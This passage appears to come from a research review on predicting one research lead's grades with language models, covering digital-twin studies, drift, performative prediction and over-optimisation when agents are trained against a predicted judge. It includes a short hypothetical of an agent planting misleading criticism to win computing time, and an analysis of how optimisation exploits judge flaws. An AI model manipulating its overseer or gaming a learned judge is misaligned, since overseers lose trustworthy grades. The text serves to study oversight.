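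The researchers put a participant's interview, survey answers or both into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They withheld the answers it had to predict, and dropped survey questions that overlapped too much with the interview or with each other. The original version of the study reported a normalised score of 0.85 on the General Social Survey. A revised version uses a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5, and has these results for 150 of the survey's questions:

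| Basis of the forecast | Raw agreement | Normalised score | Gain over the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 0.44 | −24.3 points |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.76 | 1.1 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.87 | 10.0 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 10.1 |
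| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 13.5 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 20.2 |

With both sources of information, the model closed about two thirds of the gap in accuracy between guessing the most common answer and using people's own repeat answers. This is good evidence that a model can predict individuals' answers and not just the average person's. A self-written paragraph or a list of demographic details barely improved the predictions.

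In their interviews, participants stated the answer to about one in ten of the questions and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who says she is a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. The facts mattered more than the way people talked, since a bullet-point summary of each interview gave 68.7% agreement, close to the 69.4% from the full transcript. When the researchers removed a random 80% of the transcript, agreement was still 67.1%.

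Personal information also helped predict personality. On a five-point scale, forecasts using the interview and survey answers were off by 0.47 on average, compared with 0.65 for predicting the sample average for everyone and 0.30 for people's own repeat answers. Personal information didn't help on the economic games, where forecasts were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone.

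### Digital twins in new studies

A digital twin is a model that imitates a real person using a large amount of information about them. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a public dataset for building and testing twins. It covers 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions, including personality questionnaires, tests of reasoning and choices about money. They spent an average of 2.4 hours in total answering, over four sessions in early 2025.

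For the test, the researchers held back the answers to 16 experiments on biases in judgement and a study in which participants decided whether to buy 40 products at various prices. Participants answered these questions again in the last session. The twins scored 71.7% for agreement with the original answers, with partial credit for near misses, while people's own repeat answers scored 81.7%. Dividing the first score by the second gives a normalised score of 0.88. However, random answers scored 59.2%, or 0.72 when normalised.

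Peng and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original dataset, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods. Each twin's prompt contained about 128,000 characters of the person's earlier answers. The twins scored 74.8%. The same model scored 74.6% with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and 73.4% with no personal information. Random answers scored 62.9%.

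The average correlation across people was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic facts alone, so the forecasts account for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they were meant to imitate. Changing the model or settings didn't help much, and a summary a tenth as long worked about as well as the full record.

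### Losing to the average answer

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how twins of the same people could look good in one study and poor in the next. It compares several published predictors with a simple method that forecasts a person's answer to a question as the average of other people's answers to it. The simple method scored higher in all four datasets: the two twin studies, an American election survey for which the original researchers had used the much older GPT-3, and a collection of social science experiments.

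| Dataset | Average of other people's answers | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 75.6% | 72.7% |
| The 19 follow-up studies | 76.9% | 75.8% |
| Election survey | 76.6% | 75.3% |
| Collection of experiments | 73.3% | 71.4% |

On Twin-2K-500, people's repeat answers scored 81.6%. Relative to that score, predicting the average answer scores 0.93 and the twins score 0.89. The 0.88 that Toubia and colleagues reported is therefore poor evidence that twins capture anything specific to the person.

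Human inconsistency doesn't explain why digital twins predict individuals' answers so poorly. Ahn and colleagues measured how far each person's answer was from the average answer to the same question. In the repeated Twin-2K-500 questions, 61% of the variance in these differences was stable over about four weeks, so a perfect predictor could have explained that much. The digital twins explained about 5%.

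Of the stable 61%, about 6 points come from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. The other 55 are specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people but likes coriander less. The twins captured about a third of the general tendency and only a tenth of the question-specific part. A person's earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of the question-specific part, so much of that part was predictable.

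The twins contained some personal information. When Ahn and colleagues assigned each person's forecasts in the follow-up studies to somebody else, the share of variation explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing. But the records contained more information than the twins used. A standard regression, trained on how other people with different records had answered the same question, explained 9.0% of the variation in the follow-up studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500. However, such a regression needs other people's answers to every new question. The best method in the 2018 study, which ignored who was answering, needed them too.

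In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning reduced the question-specific variation that the twins explained from 5.7 points to 0.5. This is a reason for caution about training one model on a few answers from each of many people. It is weaker evidence about a model trained on hundreds of answers from one person in a narrow domain.

### Why the results differ

In the revised study by Park and colleagues, predictions were clearly better than the most common answer, while the twins did no better than the average answer. One possible reason is that Park and colleagues used a newer model, but better models don't seem to be enough. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested several more recent models on the 17 Twin-2K-500 tasks and found agreement of 67.8% to 72.0%. The correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better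 than chance.

Organising the information about a person helps only slightly. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) rewrote the records of 100 participants under three headings: background, how the person makes decisions and how they evaluate things. This raised agreement by 1.2 to 1.3 points over the raw record.

More likely, Park and colleagues had information relevant to the questions. Someone who spends two hours talking about their family, work and beliefs reveals a lot about how they will answer a survey on the same subjects. Their answers to other questions in that survey help too. A personality questionnaire reveals much less about whether someone will buy a particular product for $8. The economic games fit this explanation, because the same model had the same information about the same people and still did no better than the average.

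Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within Twin-2K-500. The twins captured roughly a quarter of the stable question-specific differences between people on ten questions about whether participants supported certain policies, but less than 1% on the other 29 questions. The researchers couldn't tell whether the records lacked relevant information for those 29 questions or the model failed to use it.

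The scoring also differed, since Park and colleagues mostly counted exact matches and the twin studies gave partial credit, which favours forecasts near the middle of the scale. Nobody has tested all these explanations together, so it isn't clear how much each one matters.

### Success with groups

A model can predict a group's answers well without predicting how its members differ. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling a set of forecasts among the participants would leave the average and the spread unchanged but remove all information about who gave which answer. In the experiments they examined, digital twins could reproduce average human responses while providing little information about which people differed from the average.

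Even the averages aren't especially accurate. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which is about the typical error from asking eight to ten randomly chosen people. Park and colleagues compared the effects of five experiments on people and on simulations. The simulated effects were in roughly the right order from smallest to largest, but were typically about five times too large.

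Researchers can correct an error in the average by comparing the forecasts with some real people's answers. If the forecasts are five points too high for everyone, they can subtract five. But this won't show who should be above or below the average. Forecasts can also become more varied without becoming more accurate for each person. In the follow-up studies, fine-tuning raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the twins became worse at predicting individuals.

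Predictions of personality from people's writing also often have low average error. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models achieved this by predicting that each person was close to average. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but its success was limited.

Accurate predictions of group averages may be enough for a market researcher who wants to know what share of customers would buy a product, but they are little help to the research lead's group.

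### Questions that are easy or hard to forecast

The General Social Survey results suggest that people's attitudes to religion, family and public institutions are fairly predictable from enough related information. In the follow-up twin studies, correlations were higher for questions about conflict, personality, reasoning and use of technology, and lower for questions where one answer would look better to other people. The twins seemed to favour that answer.

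The evidence on politics is mixed. Ahn and colleagues found that twins were relatively good at predicting support for policies, and the share of personal variation explained was highest in the election survey, at 11%. But Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for politics than for other domains. Peng's studies covered different political subjects, such as how people judge somebody who donates to both parties, so "politics" may be too broad a category to be useful.

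Models are particularly bad at predicting people's mistakes. When Toubia and colleagues asked participants to estimate the number of African countries in the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the right answer, 54. The participants' estimates depended on whether they had first seen a high or low number, as is usual in this kind of experiment. In a task where the best strategy is to keep choosing the more likely outcome, every twin did so, compared with about 30% of people.

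Values can cause the same problem. Another question described a flu that kills 10% of those it affects and a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of twins did. A model that predicts the answer it rates as sensible will be wrong about nearly half the participants, whether or not refusing is a mistake.

Some people are harder to predict than others. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Park and colleagues found smaller gaps by education, income and political ideology when the model had both the interview and the survey answers. These gaps were no larger than the differences in how consistently the groups answered. An overseer whose judgement is valuable because it is unusual may still be harder to predict than most.

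### Tests on judges

The closest thing to a test on individual experts is probably *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which used United States Supreme Court justices' past opinions to predict how they would answer the main legal question in a later case.

A language model read a justice's earlier opinions and scored each one on 14 issues, such as natural law versus legal positivism. Averaging the scores for each issue gave the justice a profile of 14 numbers, similar to the short list of weights in a shared-feature predictor. A model then received the facts of a new case, a yes-or-no question and the profile, but not the justice's name.

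For each of 11 justices, the researchers took the five most recent cases in which the justice wrote the court's opinion and the five most recent in which the justice wrote the dissent, for a total of 110 cases. Every case had one opinion on each side, and the model had to predict the answer each opinion gave. Without a profile, it received identical information for both opinions, so its score had to be 50%.

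With profiles, ten models averaged 61.7% accuracy. The best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2%, and the worst was barely above 50%. The models correctly predicted 83% of the majority opinions but only 41% of the dissents. Without a profile, they sided with the majority 91% of the time, so the profiles moved many forecasts of dissents in the right direction, though often not far enough.

The result for dissents is discouraging for oversight, because a personal predictor is most useful when an expert departs from the usual view. The scores may also be too high. Many of these cases were probably covered in the models' training data, which would explain why the models predicted a vote with the majority so often. If so, the task was partly to guess whether the justice had dissented from a known result, which is easier than predicting a new decision.

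The justices have no normalised score because they don't decide the same case twice. The 61.7% figure also can't be compared directly with results on ordinary votes, since the researchers chose equal numbers of majority opinions and dissents. For example, *DRAssist* (2025) describes an older algorithm by Guimera and Sales-Pardo that correctly predicted 83% of individual justices' votes from past voting patterns and the other eight votes in the same case, without using the content of the case.

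### Tests on doctors

Most tests with doctors measure whether a model agrees with a doctor about as well as another doctor would. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that strong models came close to this standard when marking written answers to medical questions. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians and models ranked clinical notes by quality. In the early experiments, clinicians agreed with each other more than with the models. In the later ones, the models agreed with clinicians at least as well as clinicians agreed with each other (median rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.38 to 0.43).

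These results are useful to someone who wants an extra competent grader, but they don't show that the model can predict a particular doctor's judgements. If two doctors often disagree, a model can agree with each of them as often as they agree with each other without capturing anything distinctive about either.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that doctors often disagree, with the typical level of disagreement on a case equivalent to a 72% to 28% split. Most of the language models tested gave the same recommendation each time the researchers repeated a question, and their answers were no more varied on cases that divided the doctors. A general-purpose model's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular doctor would agree with it.

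How well a model appears to predict an expert's judgements could also depend on the expert's profession. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) found that models assessing people's need for long-term support made decisions much like physicians' but differed from psychologists, who were more likely to say that someone needed support.

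There seems to be no published test that compares a model personalised to one clinician or peer reviewer with both a generic model and that expert's own repeat judgements.

### What this suggests for the research lead

The disappointing results for twins don't necessarily apply to a predictor of the lead's grades. The twins answered questions that often had little to do with their records. The lead's record would consist of her grades for similar plans, which should be much more informative. In another of Zhang and Ma's experiments, predictions of people's personality scores were nearly as good with a small set of relevant answers as with the full record.

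Expert judgement could be harder to predict than survey answers, partly because a model may miss what an expert notices. A strong model may also spot an error that the expert would miss. If it then forecasts a low grade, its criticism may be right but its forecast wrong, because she wouldn't lower the grade for an error she hadn't noticed. This is the same mistake as assuming that everyone knows how many African countries are in the United Nations.

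Her group could measure all this itself. She would grade a set of new plans without seeing any forecasts, then regrade some of them a few weeks later to show how consistent she is. Nobody else grades the plans, so there is no average human grade to use as a baseline. The group could instead use the forecasts of a generic model that is given the same plans but no information about her. The comparison is most informative for plans she grades higher or lower than the generic model does, because only a predictor that has learned something about her should be able to forecast the difference.

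The group would need a fairly large test. Suppose the predictor is right 68% of the time and the generic model 62%, and that on 20% of plans exactly one of them is right. With 100 plans, the 95% confidence interval for the six-point advantage would run from about −3 to 15 points, so the predictor might be no better than the generic model. The interval would exclude zero with about 210 plans, or just over five weeks of her grading.

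## How a person and their predictor come to disagree

A test like this shows how well the predictor matches the lead in the month she takes it. A year later they may disagree more often, even if nobody has altered the model. This growing disagreement is called drift. Training agents to earn high forecasts can cause it, but so can ordinary use. The lead may change her standards, the agents may start writing different kinds of plan, the language model's own leanings may affect the forecasts, or the forecasts may change how she grades.

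### The person changes

Suppose two expensive experiments fail in March because each relied on a pilot result from a single lucky run. The lead starts marking down any plan that relies on one run. Such plans used to get 75 and now get 55, but a predictor trained on last year's grades still predicts 75.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studied how quickly people's judgements change by asking members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 choices within about two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

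Some of this is ordinary inconsistency, which a predictor should ignore. To look for real change, the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some people came to rely more on whichever factor mattered most to them, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each factor.

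Keswani and colleagues also trained personal models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable people, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. The rise was smaller for everyone else. As evidence of drift, the result for the least stable people is partly circular. The researchers had put people in this group partly because the models from their different sessions disagreed, so an early model was almost bound to do badly later.

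There is less evidence on experts. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the causal role of each, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The lead might similarly keep objecting to the same paragraph of a plan while changing her mind about what is wrong with it. Judgements can be far more consistent when they follow clear rules. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a researcher analysing the grammar of medieval Latin documents made the same decision at least 99% of the time when an almost identical phrase came up again weeks or months later, although it is easy to be consistent when the phrases are so similar.

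A person's standards can shift even within a session. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, a study of clinical exams, found that examiners scored the same recorded performances 6.2% lower when they saw them late in the sequence instead of early. People may not notice such changes in themselves. In *“On the same page”?*, doctors marking clinical exams couldn't accurately estimate how severe they were, and their estimates got worse after feedback on their marking. So the group can't rely on asking the lead whether she has become stricter.

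Few studies test a predictor long after collecting the record. The interview study by Park and colleagues was not longitudinal, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used people's answers to a Dutch survey before 2023 to predict their answers in 2023. GPT 5.4 matched 53.1% of the answers when its prompt included a summary of the person's record and their most relevant past answers, and 47.8% when it had no personal information. But the test questions also came from different questionnaires, so this doesn't show how much of the error was due to the passing of time. Measuring that would require predicting answers to similar questions after increasingly long delays.

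The usual remedy is to keep collecting answers and give recent ones more weight, but the faster a predictor adapts this way, the less data it relies on. If it averages the lead's last ten weeks of grades, it will be only halfway to her new standard five weeks after she changes it. If it averages only the last two weeks, it will catch up sooner but have only 80 grades to work from. In a simulation in *PREFER* (2026), a system that updated after every interaction still lagged behind a user's changing preferences.

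Asking a person about cases the predictor is unsure of reduces the number of questions needed to build it, and can also help it keep up when the person's judgements change. *PEARL* (2026) simulated a population in which three quarters of users reversed their preferences over three rounds. By the tenth round, a system that had kept trying options it was unsure about was 3.6 points ahead of one that always picked the option that seemed best. Real people may not change as neatly.

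More data won't always fix the problem. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots keep up with changing preferences, distinguishes models that never saw the preference from those that retrieved it wrongly or failed to update it. If the predictor's prompt already contains ten recent grades that show the lead's new view of single runs and it still forecasts 75, an eleventh grade probably won't help. Telling it only that time has passed probably won't help either if it behaves like the digital twins Zhang and Ma tested, which registered information about time but gave it little weight.

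### The questions change

A new version of the agents might write plans with almost no mistakes in their methods, while the lead's standards stay the same. Her record has many plans that she marked down for weak controls, but little evidence of how she chooses between two sound ones. The predictor might then give nearly all the new plans about 85, while she would give 90 to some and 40 to others whose results she thinks nobody would use.

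She might not have been able to state this standard in advance. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied people who were setting up automatic checks on a language model's outputs. They needed criteria for grading the outputs, but had to start grading to discover them. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model was doing. The paper's term for this is criteria drift.

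Some participants also gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with their earlier grades, even though they didn't think it was bad. If the lead did this, her judgement would look more consistent than it is, and the predictor would learn a standard she no longer believed in.

New criteria can be a reaction to what the person has just seen. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that people were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability after looking at outputs. It asks whether they had discovered something they cared about or were reacting to those particular examples. After a week of badly formatted plans, the lead might start taking off marks for formatting, then stop once the agents fix it.

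A predictor that does well on familiar questions may also do poorly on new ones. Peng and colleagues tested whether digital twins showed the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect in a well-known experiment but none in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the well-known experiment. A predictor of the lead could likewise do well on plans that resemble published studies and badly on more original ones.

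One partial remedy is to search her record for the most relevant past cases and add them to the prompt. In the study by Jia and colleagues, this raised GPT 5.4's match rate by about one percentage point compared with using only a summary of the person's record. Predictions remained worst for subjective questions, questions on which people's answers varied a lot, and people with unusual patterns of answers.

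The search can also help the group spot new cases. If it finds no earlier plan with a similar trade-off, the system can send the plan to the lead. But the search may match plans on the wrong features. The plan to train a model on customers' support emails would look much like earlier training plans, apart from the personal data.

### The predictor leans towards other people's views

The lead gives a grade of 40 to plans that don't say when to stop an experiment that isn't working. Most researchers mind this less, and a generic model gives such plans 70. The predictor has learned from her record, but its forecast of 46 is only 80% of the way from the generic grade to hers.

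This kind of error is common in digital twins. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. When all answers were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of twins given a full personal record differed by an average of 0.25 from those of the people they imitated, but by only 0.13 from those of twins given only demographic facts. Much of what the model added to its default answer therefore seems to have been a stereotype of people with the same age, education, politics and so on.

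A predictor's default answers lean toward particular opinions. On average, the twins' answers in that study expressed more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare than their human counterparts' answers did, along with more trust in people, more acceptance of hiring algorithms and less concern about online targeting. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes earlier research in which models exaggerated how ideologically consistent people are and often made centrist or left-leaning assumptions even when the prompt was neutral.

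*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study by Boelaert and colleagues in which the bias was strong but its direction changed unpredictably from topic to topic. A predictor of the lead could therefore be too lenient about cost and too strict about privacy, and subtracting a fixed amount of bias wouldn't correct both errors.

The strength of the pull may depend on the record. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, which had more than 900 answers from each person in 2023 alone. On held-back questions, the correlation across people reached 0.59, about three times the 0.20 in Peng and colleagues' study. These questions came from the same survey as the record, so the record was probably more relevant to them.

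A constant pull towards generic views would cause only a constant error. The error drifts if the lead's views move further from the generic ones, or if new kinds of plan leave the model with less of her record to go on. It can also change suddenly when the developers switch to a new language model. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite earlier work that found substantial differences in simulated answers between model versions. The error may also change within a single long conversation. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing a character expressed it less as the conversation went on, apparently moving towards average behaviour, so it is safer to start a fresh conversation for each forecast.

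The group can estimate the pull by comparing the lead's, the predictor's and the generic model's grades for the same plan. If forecasts reliably cover 80% of the distance from the generic grade to the lead's, the developers can correct them by dividing their distance from the generic grade by 0.8. A forecast of 46 is 24 points below the generic 70, and 24 / 0.8 = 30, which gives the correct grade of 40. If the shortfall varies by topic, they would need a separate estimate for each topic. The correction also enlarges any difference from the generic grade that was only noise.

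### The prediction changes the person

To save time, the group might show the lead a forecast and a draft comment beside each plan and let her correct them. She would then be reviewing the predictor's answers instead of giving her own.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how far people defer to suggestions like these. In the study, 410 crowd workers labelled excerpts from community conversations, for example by choosing what had led somebody to get vaccinated. Five people labelled each excerpt. In the main experiment, only 40% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by a majority of the people working without help, compared with 81% to 87% when other workers saw those labels as suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

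The workers who saw suggestions weren't faster, but they were more confident that they understood the task. Their answers would also have changed the findings of any research that relied on them. A majority of them found 19 excerpts in which someone based a decision on data, compared with 4 for a majority of the workers who saw no suggestions.

GPT-4 also appeared much more accurate when the researchers compared its labels with the answers of people who had seen its suggestions. The same labels had an F1 score of 0.79 against those answers, but 0.47 against the answers of people who had worked alone. F1 penalises both missed and wrong labels, and a perfect score is 1. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might defer less than a crowd worker. But a group could overestimate its predictor's accuracy in the same way if it measured the predictor against grades the lead had given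 after seeing the forecasts.

AI can influence the record in less obvious ways. If the lead uses a chatbot to turn her notes into comments, the predictor may learn the chatbot's usual objections as if they were hers. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a finding that simulated people become more biased as their descriptions contain more AI-written text. In their own tests, when the full record was available, all three models predicted more accurately from a person's past answers than from a written summary. The group should therefore keep the lead's rough notes and original grades, and mark any comment she wrote with AI help.

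### How feedback can improve the score

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of forecasts that influence what they forecast. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that result when people use that model. A model is at a stable point, θ*, if it is already the best fit to the data it produces:

θ* = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θ*)

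Retraining a model at a stable point leaves it unchanged. One of the paper's examples, a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, can describe how the lead approves plans. Without a forecast, she approves 70% of short plans and 30% of long ones. When she sees a forecast, her chance of approving a plan rises by a quarter of a percentage point for every point the forecast is above 50%, and falls by the same amount for every point below.

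The first predictor correctly forecasts a 70% chance of approval for a short plan. Once she sees this forecast, she approves 75% of them. The developers retrain the predictor to forecast 75%, and she approves 76.25%. After further rounds, both numbers settle at about 76.7%. If μ is the distance of her unaided approval rate from 50% and ε is the strength of the influence, the stable distance is

μ / (1 − ε) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.267

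The predictor now scores better than it did at the start because the lead's judgements have changed. She approves more short plans and fewer long ones than she would have on her own. The predictor's forecasts match her approval rate, and the verdict it rates more likely is right 77% of the time instead of 70%. Its mean squared error has fallen from 0.21 to 0.18.

Choosing the model with the lowest error, after accounting for its influence on her, would make this worse. In the example, that model's forecasts differ from 0.5 by μ / (1 − 2ε) = 0.4, so it forecasts a 90% chance that she will approve a short plan. She then approves 80% of short plans. The forecast is ten points too high, but its mean squared error is only 0.17 because the exaggeration makes her more predictable.

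Retraining doesn't always converge to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the error function is smooth and curved enough and the data don't react too strongly to changes in the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε is the strength of the reaction, γ is the least curvature of the error function and β limits how fast the function's slope can change. Even a stable model may be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model has the highest error of any model when each is tested on the data it produces.

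The loop can also combine with the pull towards a generic model's views. In the earlier example of plans with no stopping rule, the lead would give 40 and the generic model 70. Suppose every retrained predictor forecasts a grade a fifth of the way from her recorded grade to the generic model's. If she never sees the forecasts, she records 40 and the predictor settles on 46, a gap of 6 points. If she sees each forecast and moves halfway from 40 towards it, the forecast settles at 50 and her recorded grade at 45. The gap shrinks to 5 points, but the forecast is now 10 points from the grade she would have given alone.

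That assumes her private opinion stays at 40. If it gradually follows the grades she records, neither number is fixed, and both will move to 70. She and the predictor will then agree perfectly with each other and with the generic model.

As in the counterfactual loop, the group can fix this by hiding the forecast until she has recorded her own grade, and by training and testing the predictor only on these blind grades. This may not be enough once she has spent months reading forecasts, because her unaided judgement may have changed too. The group could keep a set of plans that she graded before the predictor existed and ask her to regrade some of them later. Any difference would show that her judgement had changed, but not whether the predictor caused it.

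### Which changes should the predictor follow?

Suppose the lead gives a plan 75 in January and a nearly identical plan 55 in June. She might have learned from the failed experiments that single runs are unreliable, or realised while explaining her grades to a colleague that she had been giving too much credit for novelty. She might have been tired after grading 30 plans that day. Or an agent might have filled its reports with misleading criticism of plans like this one to get computing time for its own project.

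The two grades are the same in all four cases, so a predictor that forecasts 55 in June is equally accurate in each, by any measure. But most people would want it to follow the change when she has learned a new fact or thought more carefully, and ignore it when she was tired or an agent had misled her.

Real data have the same problem. Some participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues based their choices on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or have worked out what mattered to them, and their choices alone couldn't show which. Asking people for their reasons provides more evidence. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants changed their minds about a factor while explaining their view of it, including whether it should matter that a kidney patient has dependents.

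One possible test is whether the lead would stand by the change if she knew what had caused it. She would probably disown a grade that was low because she was tired, and keep one that reflected what she had learned from the failed experiments. Even in the second case, she might be overreacting to two failures. The test also only works if she can recognise the cause, and somebody who has been thoroughly misled may defend the new opinion as her own.

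The right prediction also depends on what it is for. The predictor should allow for her being tired if the group wants to know whether she will approve a plan at five o'clock tomorrow, but not if the group wants her considered answer.

Whichever target the developers choose, they need more than her grades. She could write a line explaining any grade that departs from her usual standard, and the system could record when she gave it, what she had read and whether she had seen a forecast. These records would help developers recognise when fatigue or new facts explain the grade. They would help less with manipulation, because an agent that had talked her into the lower grade could also have given her the reason she wrote down.

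## Training a model against a predicted judge

If the lead's group rewards its agents for writing plans with high forecast grades, the predictor becomes a predicted judge. Its forecasts are then much more likely to differ from the lead's own grades than in ordinary use, because training pushes the agents towards whatever raises the forecasts, including anything the predictor overrates. A predictor that was accurate on the agents' earlier plans can therefore be badly wrong about the plans they learn to write.

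### Choosing the best of n

The same thing happens on a small scale without any training, when a group generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest forecast. Suppose the agents write n plans for a project. For 99 plans in 100, the forecast equals the grade the lead would give, and these grades range evenly from 40 to 80. One plan in 100 has a flaw that the predictor mistakes for a strength. It forecasts 90 for such a plan, and she would give it 20. On average, the chosen plan then does as follows:

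| Plans to choose from | Forecast for the chosen plan | Her grade for it | Chance that it has the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3 | 59.6 | 1% |
| 10 | 77.7 | 71.0 | 10% |
| 50 | 83.5 | 55.8 | 39% |
| 100 | 86.2 | 41.8 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 90.0 | 20.0 | over 99.9% |

Her average grade peaks at about 71, when the group chooses from seven or eight plans. With more plans, the forecast keeps rising but her grade falls, which is over-optimisation.

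A test on random plans would give little warning. The correlation between forecasts and grades is 0.83, and if she checked 100 random plans, there would be a 37% chance that none of them had the flaw. But about 20 of the 2,000 plans the agents write each week would have it, and all of those would rank above every sound plan. If the group ran the top 20 plans, almost all of them would have the flaw.

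Adding ten points to every forecast would be harmless because the ranking, and so the choice, would stay the same, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Random noise also does fairly little harm. Suppose her grades have a standard deviation of 10 and the forecasts add independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. Then 10² / (10² + 5²), or 80%, of any difference in forecasts is real, so a plan with a forecast 20 points above average will turn out about 16 points above average. The plans the group picks will be a little worse than forecast, but choosing from more plans never makes the result worse. Her grades fall only if the errors get larger or more common among the plans with the highest forecasts.

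### The curves from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true score rises and falls as a policy is optimised against a reward model. This would have taken too many human labels, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of the human and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used its 100,000 choices between pairs of answers to train and test smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-family policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

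They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the new policy π has moved from the original policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sum runs over all possible outputs y, and the result is 0 if nothing has changed. For choosing the best of n, it works out at log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

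best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes how much the policy gains at first, and β how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

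Larger reward models had a lower β, so a policy's gold score could rise further before it fell. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A policy with six billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at about the same KL divergence. Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from the original model, and in these experiments the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

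Gao and colleagues think noise explains some of the shortfall, but that the decline comes mainly from outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. The policies in the study couldn't deliberately manipulate their judge, and the researchers expected that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

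The models in this study are small and old by now, but later work has found similar curves. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization still occurs with these methods, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score.

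Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much data a judge needs. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a judge with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained smaller judges on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence, the achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to

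√(min(log M, K))

While K is small, more optimisation brings more gain. Once K reaches about log M, the comparisons contain no more information for the policy to use, and increasing K further risks over-optimisation.

If the rule holds for small records, going from 500 comparisons to 5,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 17%, so a small record of one person's judgements would provide much of the benefit. But a group relying on one would have to stop training earlier than a company with a large pool of raters.

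### Retraining the judge during training

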